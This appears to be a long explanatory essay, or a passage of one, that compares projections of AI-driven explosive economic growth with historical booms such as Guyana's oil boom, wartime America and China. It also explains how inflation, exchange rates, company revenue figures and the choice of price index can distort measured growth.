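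Guyana's output per person rose from $6,279 in 2019 to $33,035 in 2024, in 2010 dollars, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Guyana*. It grew 39 percent a year for five years, well above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The boom also accounts for most of the growth over longer periods. Guyana grew at ordinary rates until 2019, yet its growth averaged 19 percent a year over the ten years to 2024 and 9 percent over 25 years.

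But Guyana has only 0.8 million people, and it relied on the rest of the world to build its oil industry. In 2019 its imports of goods were worth 93 percent of GDP, and it ran a current-account deficit of 55 percent of GDP, so foreigners financed most of what it bought. Shipyards abroad supplied the floating platforms that pump the oil. The United States could not import equipment on that scale relative to its size. Growth of 15 percent would add about $4.5 trillion to US GDP in a year, about 170 times Guyana's entire GDP. The world as a whole can't import anything, so the comparison is weakest for projections of gross world product.

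Guyana's non-oil economy is a better test of how fast a country can build, hire and organise. It grew by 12.3 percent in 2023, 13.8 percent in 2024 and an estimated 14.3 percent in 2025, and the World Bank expects growth to slow to 8.4 percent by 2028. Oil helped pay for this growth too. Government spending rose from 27 percent of non-oil GDP in 2019 to 64 percent in 2024.

Resource booms often end badly. Pritchett and Summers estimate that Gabon's output per person grew by 9.3 percent a year from 1968 to 1976, then shrank by 2.7 percent a year in the period that followed. They exclude Equatorial Guinea from their statistics because it is small and often an extreme outlier. Werker dates the country's boom from 1989 to 2010, and its output per person fell by 8.1 percent in 2025.

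### Rebounds and relocated profits

An economy can grow quickly just by recovering lost output. American real GDP grew by almost 11 percent a year from 1933 to 1936, but that only brought it back to its 1929 level. As China recovered from the famine of the Great Leap Forward, its output per person grew by 11.2 percent a year from 1962 to 1966, including 15.5 percent in 1964, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*. But output per person in 1966 was only 5 percent higher than in 1960, so growth over those six years averaged less than 1 percent a year.

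The pandemic caused a milder drop and rebound. According to FRED, US output per person fell by 2.6 percent in 2020 and rose by 5.8 percent in 2021, which averages to growth of 1.5 percent a year over the two years.

Even Japan's long boom was partly a rebound. In Maddison's estimates, its output per person in 1950 was still about a third below its 1940 level. Growth averaged 8.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, but only 4.3 percent when measured from 1940. The 1960s are a fairer measure of how fast a country can grow by catching up with richer ones, since Japan had passed its earlier peak by then.

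The starting year matters just as much for the United States. From the bottom of the Depression in 1933 to the wartime peak in 1944, American output grew by an average of 10.1 percent a year. This does not prove that a large frontier economy can sustain double-digit growth, because much of the gain was recovery from the Depression. Starting from the previous peak in 1929 lowers the average to 5.1 percent, and 1944 output still includes weapons production.

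Irish real GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because a few multinationals transferred patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries. The profits from that property then counted towards Irish GDP, even when contract manufacturers in other countries made the goods. Irish employment grew by only about 3 percent that year. Ireland's statistics office now publishes a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion. In 2025, Irish output per person rose by 10.5 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in France and Germany, and multinationals were again responsible for much of the increase.

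### How long booms last

Pritchett and Summers found 28 periods in which a country's output per person grew by more than 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, although their method could not detect a period shorter than eight. Growth slowed after 19 of the 21 periods that had ended, and sped up only in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. Median growth in the next period was 2.1 percent, about the world average.

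"Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean" (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) concludes that fast growth tends to fade even when nobody can say why. A country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next, with correlations of only 0.24 to 0.36. Brazil's output per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, then hardly at all for 22 years.

In *The Growth Report* (2008), the Commission on Growth and Development, a group of policymakers and economists, identified 13 economies that had grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or longer: Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. At that rate, output becomes 5.4 times as large in 25 years.

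The two findings are compatible because the Commission measured growth in total output, which includes population growth, and a 25-year average can include a slow decade. Indonesia and Thailand are on the Commission's list, but their output per person grew by less than 5 percent a year over the 29-year periods that Pritchett and Summers identify. All 13 economies were well behind the frontier when their booms began.

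China offers a partial test of the argument that booms fade. In 2014 Pritchett and Summers put China's growth in output per person at 9.7 percent a year for 2000 to 2010. Their regression predicted 5.0 percent a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 percent for the following decade. Official figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China* show that growth averaged 5.5 percent a year from 2020 to 2024. Growth has slowed much as they expected, but without the sudden stop they considered a real danger.

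The same statistics give a rough idea of what would normally follow an AI boom. For countries growing faster than average, about 44 percent of the excess carried over to the next decade. If average growth is 2 percent and a country has grown by 15 percent a year, its expected growth in the next decade is

2 + 0.44 × (15 − 2) = 7.7 percent

Few countries have grown anywhere near that fast, so this applies the statistics well beyond the data they are based on. It also assumes that the average growth rate won't change. If AI raised growth everywhere, there would be no reason to expect growth to return to 2 percent.

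### Setting the projections against the record

The table shows how long economies have kept up average growth of 5, 10, 15 and 30 percent a year. The figures for the United States and Ireland are for total output, and the others are per person.

| Cause | Size of economy | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Up to 1.3 billion people (China) | About 30 years | Single years; 9.7% for a decade | Not sustained | No case |
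| War | 132 million people (United States, 1940) | 11 years | 5 years | 4 years | No case |
| Oil | 0.8 million people (Guyana) | 25 years | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| Rebound | China in the 1960s | 4 years | 4 years | One year | No case |
| Relocated profits | Under 5 million people (Ireland) | One year | One year | One year | No case |

Growth of 5 percent a year, the top of the range that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, would be ordinary for a country catching up with richer ones but remarkable for a rich country, since American output per person grew by only 3.2 percent a year in its best decade without a world war. Amodei's 10 percent is about what China achieved in its best decade, and his 15 percent matches American growth in wartime. The only sustained precedent here for 30 percent is a very small country that found oil.

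These cases show that societies can absorb very fast change. South Koreans who started work in 1962 saw incomes rise sevenfold before they retired, and the country built the housing, power stations and schools it needed. In Guyana, consumer prices never rose by more than about 7 percent a year while output per person quintupled. Fast growth didn't require good institutions either. Werker found that countries growing by 10 percent or more scored worse on every measure of the business environment than those growing by 6 or 7 percent, though many of them were pumping oil, which needs less from the rest of the economy. So it is hard to argue that permits, training and construction would hold any country to 3 or 4 percent.

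But none of these cases shows a large frontier economy sustaining such growth through new technology. This is weaker evidence against an AI boom than it seems, because catch-up growth is fast when better methods exist that people are not yet using. If AI could do most work cheaply, even the richest countries would be far behind what the available technology allowed, and they could grow quickly while they adopted it. But with no richer country to copy, they would have to work out for themselves how to reorganise firms around AI. They would also have to build most of the equipment themselves, which Guyana did not have to do.

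The American economy during the Second World War is the closest match in size and speed to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Output rose by 64 percent in the three years to 1943, compared with 40 percent over three and a half years in the scenario. But the government bought nearly all of the additional wartime output, and millions of unemployed people were available to produce it. In the scenario, unemployment rises to 11.9 percent, so machines would have to produce the additional output, and demand for it would have to come from buyers other than the military.

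## How do figures that include inflation distort the comparison?

In current dollars, which include inflation, American output per person grew by 9.5 percent a year from 1971 to 1981, and by 11.8 percent in 1978 alone, according to FRED's *Gross domestic product per capita*. That is about the low end of the range Amodei expects from AI, yet the 1970s are known for stagnation. Most of the increase was inflation. Real GDP grew by 3.1 percent a year over the same decade, or about 2 percent per person.

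### From nominal to real growth

Nominal GDP can grow because each person produces more, because there are more people, or because prices are higher. The three effects multiply:

(1 + nominal growth) = (1 + real growth per person) × (1 + population growth) × (1 + inflation)

Suppose nominal GDP grows by 5 percent while prices rise by 3 percent and the population by 0.5 percent. Even if real output per person stayed the same, higher prices and a larger population would multiply nominal GDP by 1.03 × 1.005, or about 1.035. Dividing 1.05 by 1.035 gives 1.014, so real output per person grows by about 1.4 percent, less than a third of the nominal growth rate.

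The United States came close to this example in 2025. Nominal GDP rose by 5.0 percent, from $29.3 trillion to $30.8 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)*. Real GDP rose by 2.1 percent, which implies inflation of 2.8 percent. The population grew by about half a percent, so real output per person grew by 1.6 percent.

Subtracting inflation from nominal growth gives a good estimate of real growth when both rates are low, but not when they are high. If nominal GDP grows by 50 percent and prices rise by 30 percent, subtraction gives real growth of 20 percent, but dividing 1.50 by 1.30 gives the correct figure of 15.4 percent.

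Amodei and Aschenbrenner probably mean real growth, though neither says so. The table shows how much the comparison would change if their figures included inflation, assuming that the population grows by 0.5 percent a year.

| Nominal growth | Real growth per person at 2% inflation | Real growth per person at 6% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | −1.4% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
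| 30% | 26.8% | 22.0% |

Inflation distorts the comparison most for modest projections. Nominal growth of 5 percent could mean anything from a good year to a recession, depending on inflation, while growth of 30 percent would be unprecedented for a large economy whether real or nominal.

Converting nominal growth to real growth also requires the right measure of inflation. In its August estimate for the second quarter of 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) reported nominal growth of 8.0 percent and real growth of 1.5 percent, which implies that the prices of what the country produced rose at an annual rate of 6.4 percent. In the same release, consumer prices rose by 5.3 percent, or by 3.6 percent without food and energy. Adjusting nominal growth with the 3.6 percent figure would give real growth of 4.2 percent, almost three times the official estimate. Consumer prices include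 imports and leave out exports and business equipment, so they can move differently from the prices of a country's own output. Combining figures from different releases also causes errors, because BEA later revised its estimate of real growth that quarter upwards.

### Four multiples for the same economy

The gap between nominal and real growth becomes very large over several decades. In 1960, American output per person was $3,001 at that year's prices, or about $542 billion in total for a population of about 181 million. At 2017 prices, total output was $3.5 trillion in 1960, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, and $23.9 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*.

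| US output | 1960 | 2025 | Multiple | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, nominal | $542 billion | $30.8 trillion | 57 | 6.4% |
| Per person, nominal | $3,001 | $90,012 | 30 | 5.4% |
| Total, real (2017 dollars) | $3.5 trillion | $23.9 trillion | 6.8 | 3.0% |
| Per person, real (2017 dollars) | $19,400 | $69,800 | 3.6 | 2.0% |

Nominal GDP did rise 57-fold over those 65 years, but output per person rose only 3.6-fold. Prices also became 8.3 times as high and the population 1.9 times as large, and the three increases multiply together.

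Suppose a forecaster says that AI will make Americans ten times as rich by 2041. Without adjusting for inflation, output per person rose tenfold between 1960 and 1996, from $3,001 to $29,932. Measured against that rise, the forecast implies 36 years of growth in 15, a little more than twice the usual pace. But at the real growth rate of 2 percent a year, a tenfold rise takes 116 years, so the forecast implies nearly eight times the usual pace. Real output per person has risen only about sevenfold since 1929, when the official figures begin.

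Inflation can also distort comparisons over shorter periods. Nominal output per person rose 6.4-fold between 1964 and 1989, which would make a projected sixfold rise over the next 25 years look like a repeat of recent history. Real GDP rose only 2.3-fold in that time, and part of that increase came from population growth.

These multiples use figures published before the latest annual revision. In *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), BEA announced changes to the estimates from 2021 onwards. Such revisions hardly affect a comparison over 65 years. If the new figures raised 2025 real GDP by 1 percent, the real multiple would rise from 6.8 to 6.9.

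### Which year's dollars?

The table's two totals for 2025, $30.8 trillion and $23.9 trillion, describe the same output, the first at 2025 prices and the second at 2017 prices, which were lower. Statisticians have to choose some year's prices for a real series, but the choice doesn't affect growth because it scales every year's output by the same factor. Output per person in 1960 was about $25,000 at 2025 prices and $19,400 at 2017 prices, and it has risen 3.6-fold by either measure. Comparing two figures that use different years' dollars causes errors.

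The $44.4 trillion economy in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which is at 2025 prices, invites this error. Jack Clark's remark in Bangkok, as Financial Express quotes it, didn't include a price year. By 2030 the same output will have a higher price tag. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year for five years, it becomes

$44.4 trillion × 1.025^5 = $50.2 trillion

Both figures describe the same economy, but each has to be compared with a baseline at the same prices. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts the path without AI, which reaches $33.56 trillion in January 2030 at 2025 prices. At 2030 prices, that is $38.0 trillion.

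| Extreme scenario | Compared with | Apparent gain | Is the comparison valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44.4 trillion (2025 prices) | $33.6 trillion: 2030 without AI, 2025 prices | 32% | Yes, shows the effect of AI |
| $50.2 trillion (2030 prices) | $38.0 trillion: 2030 without AI, 2030 prices | 32% | Yes, shows the effect of AI |
| $44.4 trillion (2025 prices) | $30.8 trillion: 2025, 2025 prices | 44% | Yes, shows total real growth since 2025 |
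| $50.2 trillion (2030 prices) | $30.8 trillion: 2025, 2025 prices | 63% | No, includes five years of inflation |
| $50.2 trillion (2030 prices) | $33.6 trillion: 2030 without AI, 2025 prices | 50% | No, counts inflation as a gain from AI |
| $44.4 trillion (2025 prices) | $38.0 trillion: 2030 without AI, 2030 prices | 17% | No, hides almost half of the gain |
| $44.4 trillion (2025 prices) | $23.9 trillion: 2025, 2017 prices | 86% | No, includes eight years of inflation |

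Even a careful reader could easily use figures in 2017 dollars by mistake, because the official series labelled "real GDP" is in those dollars. Using figures at future prices is just as easy a mistake, since government budget forecasts usually give future GDP that way. Someone who compared such a forecast for 2030 with the extreme scenario's $44.4 trillion would conclude that even that scenario was rather mild.

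A reporter a few years from now could make the opposite mistake. With real growth of 2 percent and inflation of 2.5 percent, American nominal GDP would pass $44.4 trillion in 2034 even without AI. With inflation of 5 percent, it would already be almost $43 trillion in 2030, and the reporter could write that the extreme scenario had nearly come true.

Wages also need to be adjusted for inflation. In the extreme scenario, pay in the occupations that AI can affect is 11.5 percent lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI. If real wages would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, real pay in those occupations would be about 5 percent below its mid-2026 level. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, however, the average salary would be about 3 percent higher in dollars, so office workers could get small raises every year even as their pay bought less.

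### When prices fall

Inflation usually makes growth look faster than it is, while falling prices make it look slower. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* shows American nominal GDP falling slightly, from $104.6 billion in 1929 to $102.9 billion in 1940. But prices were about 18 percent lower by 1940, and FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* shows that real output had grown by 20 percent.

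AI could produce a much larger gap. Suppose it makes most goods and services cheaper to produce, competition passes the savings on to customers, and total spending grows by only 4 percent a year. If real output grows by 15 percent, prices must fall:

1.04 / 1.15 = 0.904

If nominal GDP grew by 4 percent in a year while real GDP grew by 15 percent, prices would fall by 9.6 percent. If real GDP grew by 30 percent instead, prices would fall by 20 percent. In both cases, nominal GDP growth would look like that of an ordinary year.

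Central banks try to prevent prices from falling like this. The US Federal Reserve aims for consumer prices to rise by 2 percent a year. If AI pushed inflation below that, the Fed would set interest rates lower than it otherwise would, to get people and firms to borrow and spend more. If it succeeded, and the prices of everything the country produced also rose by 2 percent, real growth of 15 percent would mean nominal growth of 17.3 percent. The boom would then be just as visible in nominal GDP as in real GDP.

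AI products could still become much cheaper, because the target applies only to average prices. If half of consumer spending went to things whose prices fell by 10 percent, prices in the other half would have to rise by 14 percent for inflation to be 2 percent. Haircuts and nursing care might become expensive very quickly while software became nearly free. Large price cuts for particular AI services are therefore weak evidence about whether nominal GDP will grow slowly.

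The gap could still arise in two ways. The Fed might miss its target, as the Bank of Japan did for years when Japanese prices fell despite interest rates near zero. Or AI might mainly lower the prices of things households don't buy, such as factory equipment and exports. The average price of American output could then fall while consumer prices rose by exactly 2 percent. Some economists would prefer central banks to aim for steady growth in nominal GDP, and under that policy falling prices would be the intended result of a real boom.

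Korinek and colleagues' model fixes the average price of output at one, so it has no inflation or deflation and its growth rates are real. To predict nominal GDP in the extreme scenario, one has to add an assumption about what the central bank would do.

### Adding up countries with different currencies

Gross world product raises another problem with prices, because adding up countries' output requires a common currency. At market exchange rates, the total is between $110 trillion and $120 trillion. The World Bank's estimate of about $180 trillion for 2025 uses purchasing-power parity (PPP), which values the same goods and services equally wherever people buy them. A haircut costs much less in India than in the United States, so converting at market exchange rates counts an Indian haircut as a fraction of an American one, while PPP gives them the same value if they are equally good.

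The choice between market exchange rates and PPP affects measured world growth as well as size, because world growth is an average of national growth rates weighted by each economy's share of output. Suppose the world consists of a rich country growing by 2 percent and a poor country growing by 6 percent. If the poor country accounts for a quarter of output at market exchange rates, the world grows by 3 percent. If it accounts for half at PPP, the world grows by 4 percent, even though neither country has produced anything more. Poorer countries have been growing faster than rich ones, so world growth at PPP is often about half a percentage point higher than at market exchange rates.

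An AI boom that began in the United States could reverse this. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates but only about 15 percent at PPP. If American output grew by 15 percent in a year and output everywhere else by 3 percent, world growth would be

0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 3 = 6.0 percent

at market exchange rates, and

0.15 × 15 + 0.85 × 3 = 4.8 percent

at PPP. Either rate would be remarkable, but both are far below Davidson's threshold of 30 percent for gross world product.

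Changes in exchange rates can also look like growth or decline. Measured in dollars, Japan's GDP fell from about $6.3 trillion in 2012 to about $4.0 trillion in 2024 because the yen lost nearly half its value against the dollar, even though Japan produced a little more in 2024 than in 2012. Growth figures for the world or for several countries should therefore hold both prices and exchange rates constant, whichever conversion they use.

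PPP is better for judging how much people can consume, and market exchange rates are better for judging what a country can buy abroad. Mixing them is a mistake. For example, dividing American GDP in ordinary dollars by a world total at PPP makes the US share of the world economy look much smaller than it is at market exchange rates.

### Company revenue

AI companies' sales have grown far faster than any economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of the year, and reached about $30 billion by the spring of 2026. These figures are nominal, but inflation of a few percent hardly matters when sales grow ninefold in a year. There are more serious problems with citing them as a sign that explosive growth has already begun, as people sometimes do, because they measure something other than output and start from a tiny base.

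Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, which is what a company would earn in a year if sales stayed at that level. When a company is growing very fast, its run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. For example, if the run rate climbed from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 at a steady percentage rate, revenue for the whole year would be about $3.6 billion.

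GDP counts value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it pays other companies for the things it uses up in production. An AI company that has $30 billion in revenue and spends $20 billion of it on rented computers and other services adds $10 billion to GDP. Its suppliers' contribution counts separately, and the share from suppliers abroad doesn't count towards American GDP. Adding up the revenues of chip makers, cloud companies and AI companies would therefore count much of the same output two or three times.

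Some of the revenue also replaces other spending. If a firm cancels a $1 million software contract and spends the money on AI services, an AI company's revenue rises but total spending doesn't. GDP grows only if the economy produces more as a result, perhaps because the AI is better or because the old supplier's employees find other productive work.

Even if all of Anthropic's revenue had been value added in the United States, its $21 billion increase, from $9 billion to $30 billion, would have added less than 0.1 percent to American GDP. A company this small can grow by several hundred percent because it can hire people, rent computers and win customers from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy can't do.

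Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023. Another three years at that pace would take it to $9 trillion, equal to 29 percent of American GDP in 2025. Three more would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 20 times the world's current output at market exchange rates. Either the company's growth slows dramatically or the world economy grows explosively, and we can't tell which from the revenue figures alone.

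Revenue figures that include inflation are still some evidence of AI's effect on growth. Customers who pay trillions of dollars for AI would presumably be getting a lot of work done with it, so revenue on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the lowest growth projections. Revenue can also understate AI's contribution, since a firm that pays $1 million for a service may save $5 million by using it. Those savings don't appear in the AI company's accounts, but they raise real GDP if the firm uses them to produce more. Korinek and colleagues also point out that people use AI for unpaid work at home, and most of that value isn't counted in GDP.

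## Can inflation-adjusted GDP itself misstate an AI boom?

Real GDP removes the effect of rising prices, but statisticians still need prices to calculate it. They can't add loaves to haircuts and software, so they weight each product by its price. The choice of which year's prices to use hardly matters while relative prices stay about the same. If AI made some products almost free while others kept their price, the measured size of the boom could depend mostly on that choice.

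### One economy, several growth rates

Suppose people spend $50 on computing and $50 on housing. A breakthrough raises computing output tenfold and cuts its price by 90 percent, while nothing changes in housing. People still spend $50 on each, so nominal GDP stays at $100.

To measure real growth, let p₀ and q₀ be the price and quantity of each good before the breakthrough, and p₁ and q₁ the price and quantity afterwards. A Laspeyres index values everything at the old prices:

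Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = (500 + 50) / (50 + 50) = 5.5

A Paasche index values everything at the new prices, at which the original amount of computing would have cost only $5:

Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ = (50 + 50) / (5 + 50) = 1.8

A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, or the square root of their product:

√(5.5 × 1.82) = 3.2

At the old prices, the economy has grown by 450 percent, because every additional unit of computing counts as much as the scarce units people had before. At the new prices, it has grown by 82 percent, because every unit, including those scarce ones, counts for very little. The value of the additional computing to its buyers probably lies somewhere in between. This is the argument for the Fisher index, which puts growth at 216 percent.

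Updating the prices more often narrows the gap. Suppose the same change took ten years, with computing output growing 25.9 percent a year and people always spending half their money on computing. Statisticians could calculate growth for each year separately and multiply the results, which is called chaining. Chaining the yearly Laspeyres figures gives 3.4-fold growth, chaining the Paasche figures gives 3.0-fold growth, and the Fisher result is still 3.2-fold.

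The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has used a chained Fisher index for its headline figures since 1996. Before that, it valued output at the prices of a single base year, and falling computer prices were making the results unreliable. The economist Karl Whelan later applied the old method to 1998, a good but not extraordinary year for the American economy. He calculated growth of 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices, and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The last figure is well above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

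### Why measured growth looks so steady

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) notes that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, even though people now commonly own laptops and smartphones that nobody could have bought then at any price. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, attributes this to the choice of prices used to value goods. He guesses that the price of a transistor has fallen at least a trillionfold. The transistors on one modern chip would therefore be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, while all the transistors of 1960 would be worth practically nothing at recent prices.

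Wentworth gives the example of an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, each at $1 a unit. The price of brass then falls by 90 percent and its output rises fivefold. Total output triples at the old prices but grows by only 36 percent at the new ones. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least. He argues that even a huge jump in AI would leave the real GDP curve smooth, because statisticians would calculate it at prices from after the jump. If so, we could infer almost nothing from steady past growth about how suddenly AI might advance.

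Wentworth acknowledges, though, that the official American figures are chained. He thinks this makes little difference to the lesson, but chaining weakens the claim about a sudden jump. A chained index measures each year's growth using what people spent around that time, so later price falls don't reduce it. By the Fisher formula, the economy in his example doubles, even though total spending falls from $6 to $4.50. A sudden advance in something people spend a lot on would therefore show up in the year it happened.

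Chaining doesn't stop the effect from fading as people spend a smaller share of their money on the improved product. Suppose an industry accounts for 20 percent of spending. Its output doubles every year, but its price falls by 60 percent, so its revenue shrinks by a fifth. If total spending stays the same, the industry's cumulative contribution to the logarithm of real GDP is roughly

0.20 × ln 2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.20 × ln 2 × 5 = ln 2

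Even if the industry's output kept doubling forever, it would only double GDP. If its revenue grew instead, its contribution would get larger every year. So whether an AI boom would fade from the statistics this way depends on how much more people buy when AI makes something cheaper.

A small contribution to GDP may be accurate. Early computers ran payrolls and guided rockets, while much of today's computing power streams videos. As people get more of something, they usually put each extra unit to a less important use, and its lower price reflects that.

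Wentworth later added that GDP at 1960 prices would be a poor measure of well-being but a good measure of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) rejects old prices even as a measure of how much an economy has changed. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the previous year's prices would be enormous, but the main change would be free orange juice for people on the beach.

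### The cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that industries without technical progress tend to become more expensive, an effect economists call the cost disease. A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long to play now as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep going to them, a growing share of spending goes to an industry whose productivity hardly improves, which slows the growth of the whole economy.

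Farming became so productive that it now matters less to growth. About half of American workers farmed in 1870, but farms now produce only around 1 percent of GDP. Doubling farm productivity raises total output by about 32 percent if farming accounts for 40 percent of spending (2^0.40 = 1.32), but by only 0.7 percent if it accounts for 1 percent.

The cost disease slows real GDP growth even if statisticians record every price and quantity perfectly. It works through the same mechanism as Jones and Tonetti's "weak links". The usual version of the argument assumes that some work, such as nursing or live performance, still needs people. If machines could do everything, it might seem that nothing would hold growth back.

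### Could full automation slow measured growth?

Trammell disagrees. He argued in early 2025 that full automation could leave measured growth flat or even reduce it. Explaining the idea on an Epoch AI podcast that October, he said that real GDP "is not a quantity", because its value depends on the order in which things happened.

The argument starts from the way real growth is calculated. For small changes,

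real growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

for all goods.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example with two goods. At first the economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 percent a year. People can enjoy only so much food in a day, so they gradually spend a larger share of their money on music. When each good takes half of spending, GDP grows by 3 percent a year, and growth eventually falls towards 1 percent. Without the quartets, it would have stayed at 5 percent. People are better off with music, but GDP ends up far higher without it.

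This could happen after full automation if AI creates new products that improve more slowly than the old ones. Trammell gives two reasons to expect that. First, researchers would have to divide their effort among more products. If a given amount of research can raise one good's productivity by 5 percent a year, spreading it over five goods raises each good's productivity by only 1 percent. Second, producers often learn by making things, and they make new products in small quantities at first. But new products don't always improve slowly. Trammell notes that semiconductors improved much faster than older goods such as musical performances.

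In a more extreme model, he treats every product like a book. Anyone can now open unlimited digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* for free, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Every product in the model eventually becomes available in infinite quantities, but by then people have moved their spending to something newer, so GDP growth never changes.

The point about order is easier to see with numbers. Suppose people spend half their money on food and half on music. If the supply of food doubles, its share of spending falls from 50 to 20 percent, because people have had enough. If the supply of music doubles, the shares stay the same. When food doubles first, its weight averages about 35 percent while it grows, and music then grows with a weight of 80 percent. Chained GDP rises by a factor of

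2^0.35 × 2^0.80 = 2.2

When music doubles first, GDP rises by a factor of

2^0.50 × 2^0.35 = 1.8

Both economies start with the same goods and end with exactly twice as much of each.

The order would make no difference if everyone had the same tastes and divided their money in the same proportions at every level of income. But poor people spend a far larger share of their income on food than rich people do. Better data can't solve this problem. Trammell accepts that GDP still works well in practice for comparing countries in the same year or the same country in different decades, but he doubts that it is a good guide to which of two possible futures would be better.

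Trammell gives good reasons why slow measured growth wouldn't prove that AI had changed little, but he doesn't predict slow growth. On the podcast, he said it would be odd for growth to stay as low as it is now indefinitely, though it might be modest for a while as the world began to look very different. In his essay, he gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. If everything is automated and no such limit applies, the middle range of his estimates for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. His median across these cases is ten times today's rate, or roughly 30 percent a year for the world economy, which is Davidson's threshold.

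### How much AI output is there already?

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the American AI economy produced about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output is growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. This Peterson Institute for International Economics brief summarises their longer paper, *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026). Korinek is also the lead author of the Anthropic scenarios.

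They used estimates of AI data centres' electricity use to work out how many hours each type of chip ran, then multiplied the hours by rental prices. This put spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They assumed that half the computing went to training and research and half to running finished models for users. They then added the profit and software built on top of those models and subtracted electricity and labour. The result, which they call AI GDP, rose 145 percent, from $102 billion in 2024 to $251 billion in 2025.

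Most of the real growth comes from adjusting for quality. The lowest price per unit of text for a given level of performance on standard tests fell by about 97 percent a year. Because models also gave longer answers, Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the effective price fell by 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as it had the year before. For training, they assumed that better methods roughly tripled what a given amount of computing could achieve. With these adjustments, real AI GDP grew by 2,658 percent in 2025, to nearly 28 times its level a year earlier.

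Official statisticians also adjust for quality. One method, called hedonic adjustment, treats a computer as a bundle of features, such as speed and memory, and tracks the price of an unchanged bundle. According to Conversable Economist, the official American price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. That is about 10 percent a year, so 94 percent is a very large adjustment by comparison.

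The share of AI in the whole economy is so small that the index formula largely determines its effect on growth. AI GDP was 0.35 percent of US GDP in 2024 and 0.81 percent in 2025. If all of it counted as final output and nothing else in the economy grew, its contribution to real growth in 2025 would be:

| Method | Contribution to US growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Laspeyres, at 2024 prices | 9.3 points |
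| Paasche, at 2025 prices | 0.8 points |
| Fisher, comparing the two years directly | 5.0 points |
| Fisher, chained over four equal quarterly steps | 2.0 points |

The Laspeyres figure comes from multiplying 0.35 percent by 2,658 percent. It values each unit of AI output in 2025 at its 2024 price, although buyers would never have bought so much at that price. Even the Fisher index doesn't fully solve the problem when output changes this much in one step, which is why quarterly chaining reduces the result from 5 points to 2.

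Korinek and McKelvey say that AI could have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if the quality improvements passed fully into final output. They don't claim that this happened, or that errors in measuring AI are now large enough to affect the headline figures much.

In another of their results, real AI GDP reaches $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 dollars, which is more than the entire American economy produced. Actual spending was $251 billion, so the result doesn't mean that AI has overtaken the rest of the economy. The real figure is so large because the index tracks a tiny industry's growth through two years of collapsing prices and expresses the result at the starting year's prices.

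Performance on tests may also be a poor guide to economic value. Conversable Economist points out that 2,000 percent more quality-adjusted output doesn't mean 2,000 percent more value to users. Someone who asks AI to tidy up an email gains little if the next model is better at mathematics.

### Why most of this would not enter GDP directly

Much of AI's output is an intermediate product, which firms buy to make something else. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million on AI every year, and this year's AI is 16 times as good as last year's. After adjustment for quality, the AI company's real output has risen 16-fold, but so have the law firm's real purchases, and the two changes cancel out in GDP. GDP rises only if the law firm's own output improves, for example because it handles more cases with the same staff.

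Statisticians could also miss that improvement if the firm gave better advice at the same price. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, add that much AI arrives inside products such as office software, where its contribution is hard to separate from that of the rest of the product. They compare this with the early factories, where figures on purchases between industries would have shown more steam engines and cotton, but not the new way of organising work.

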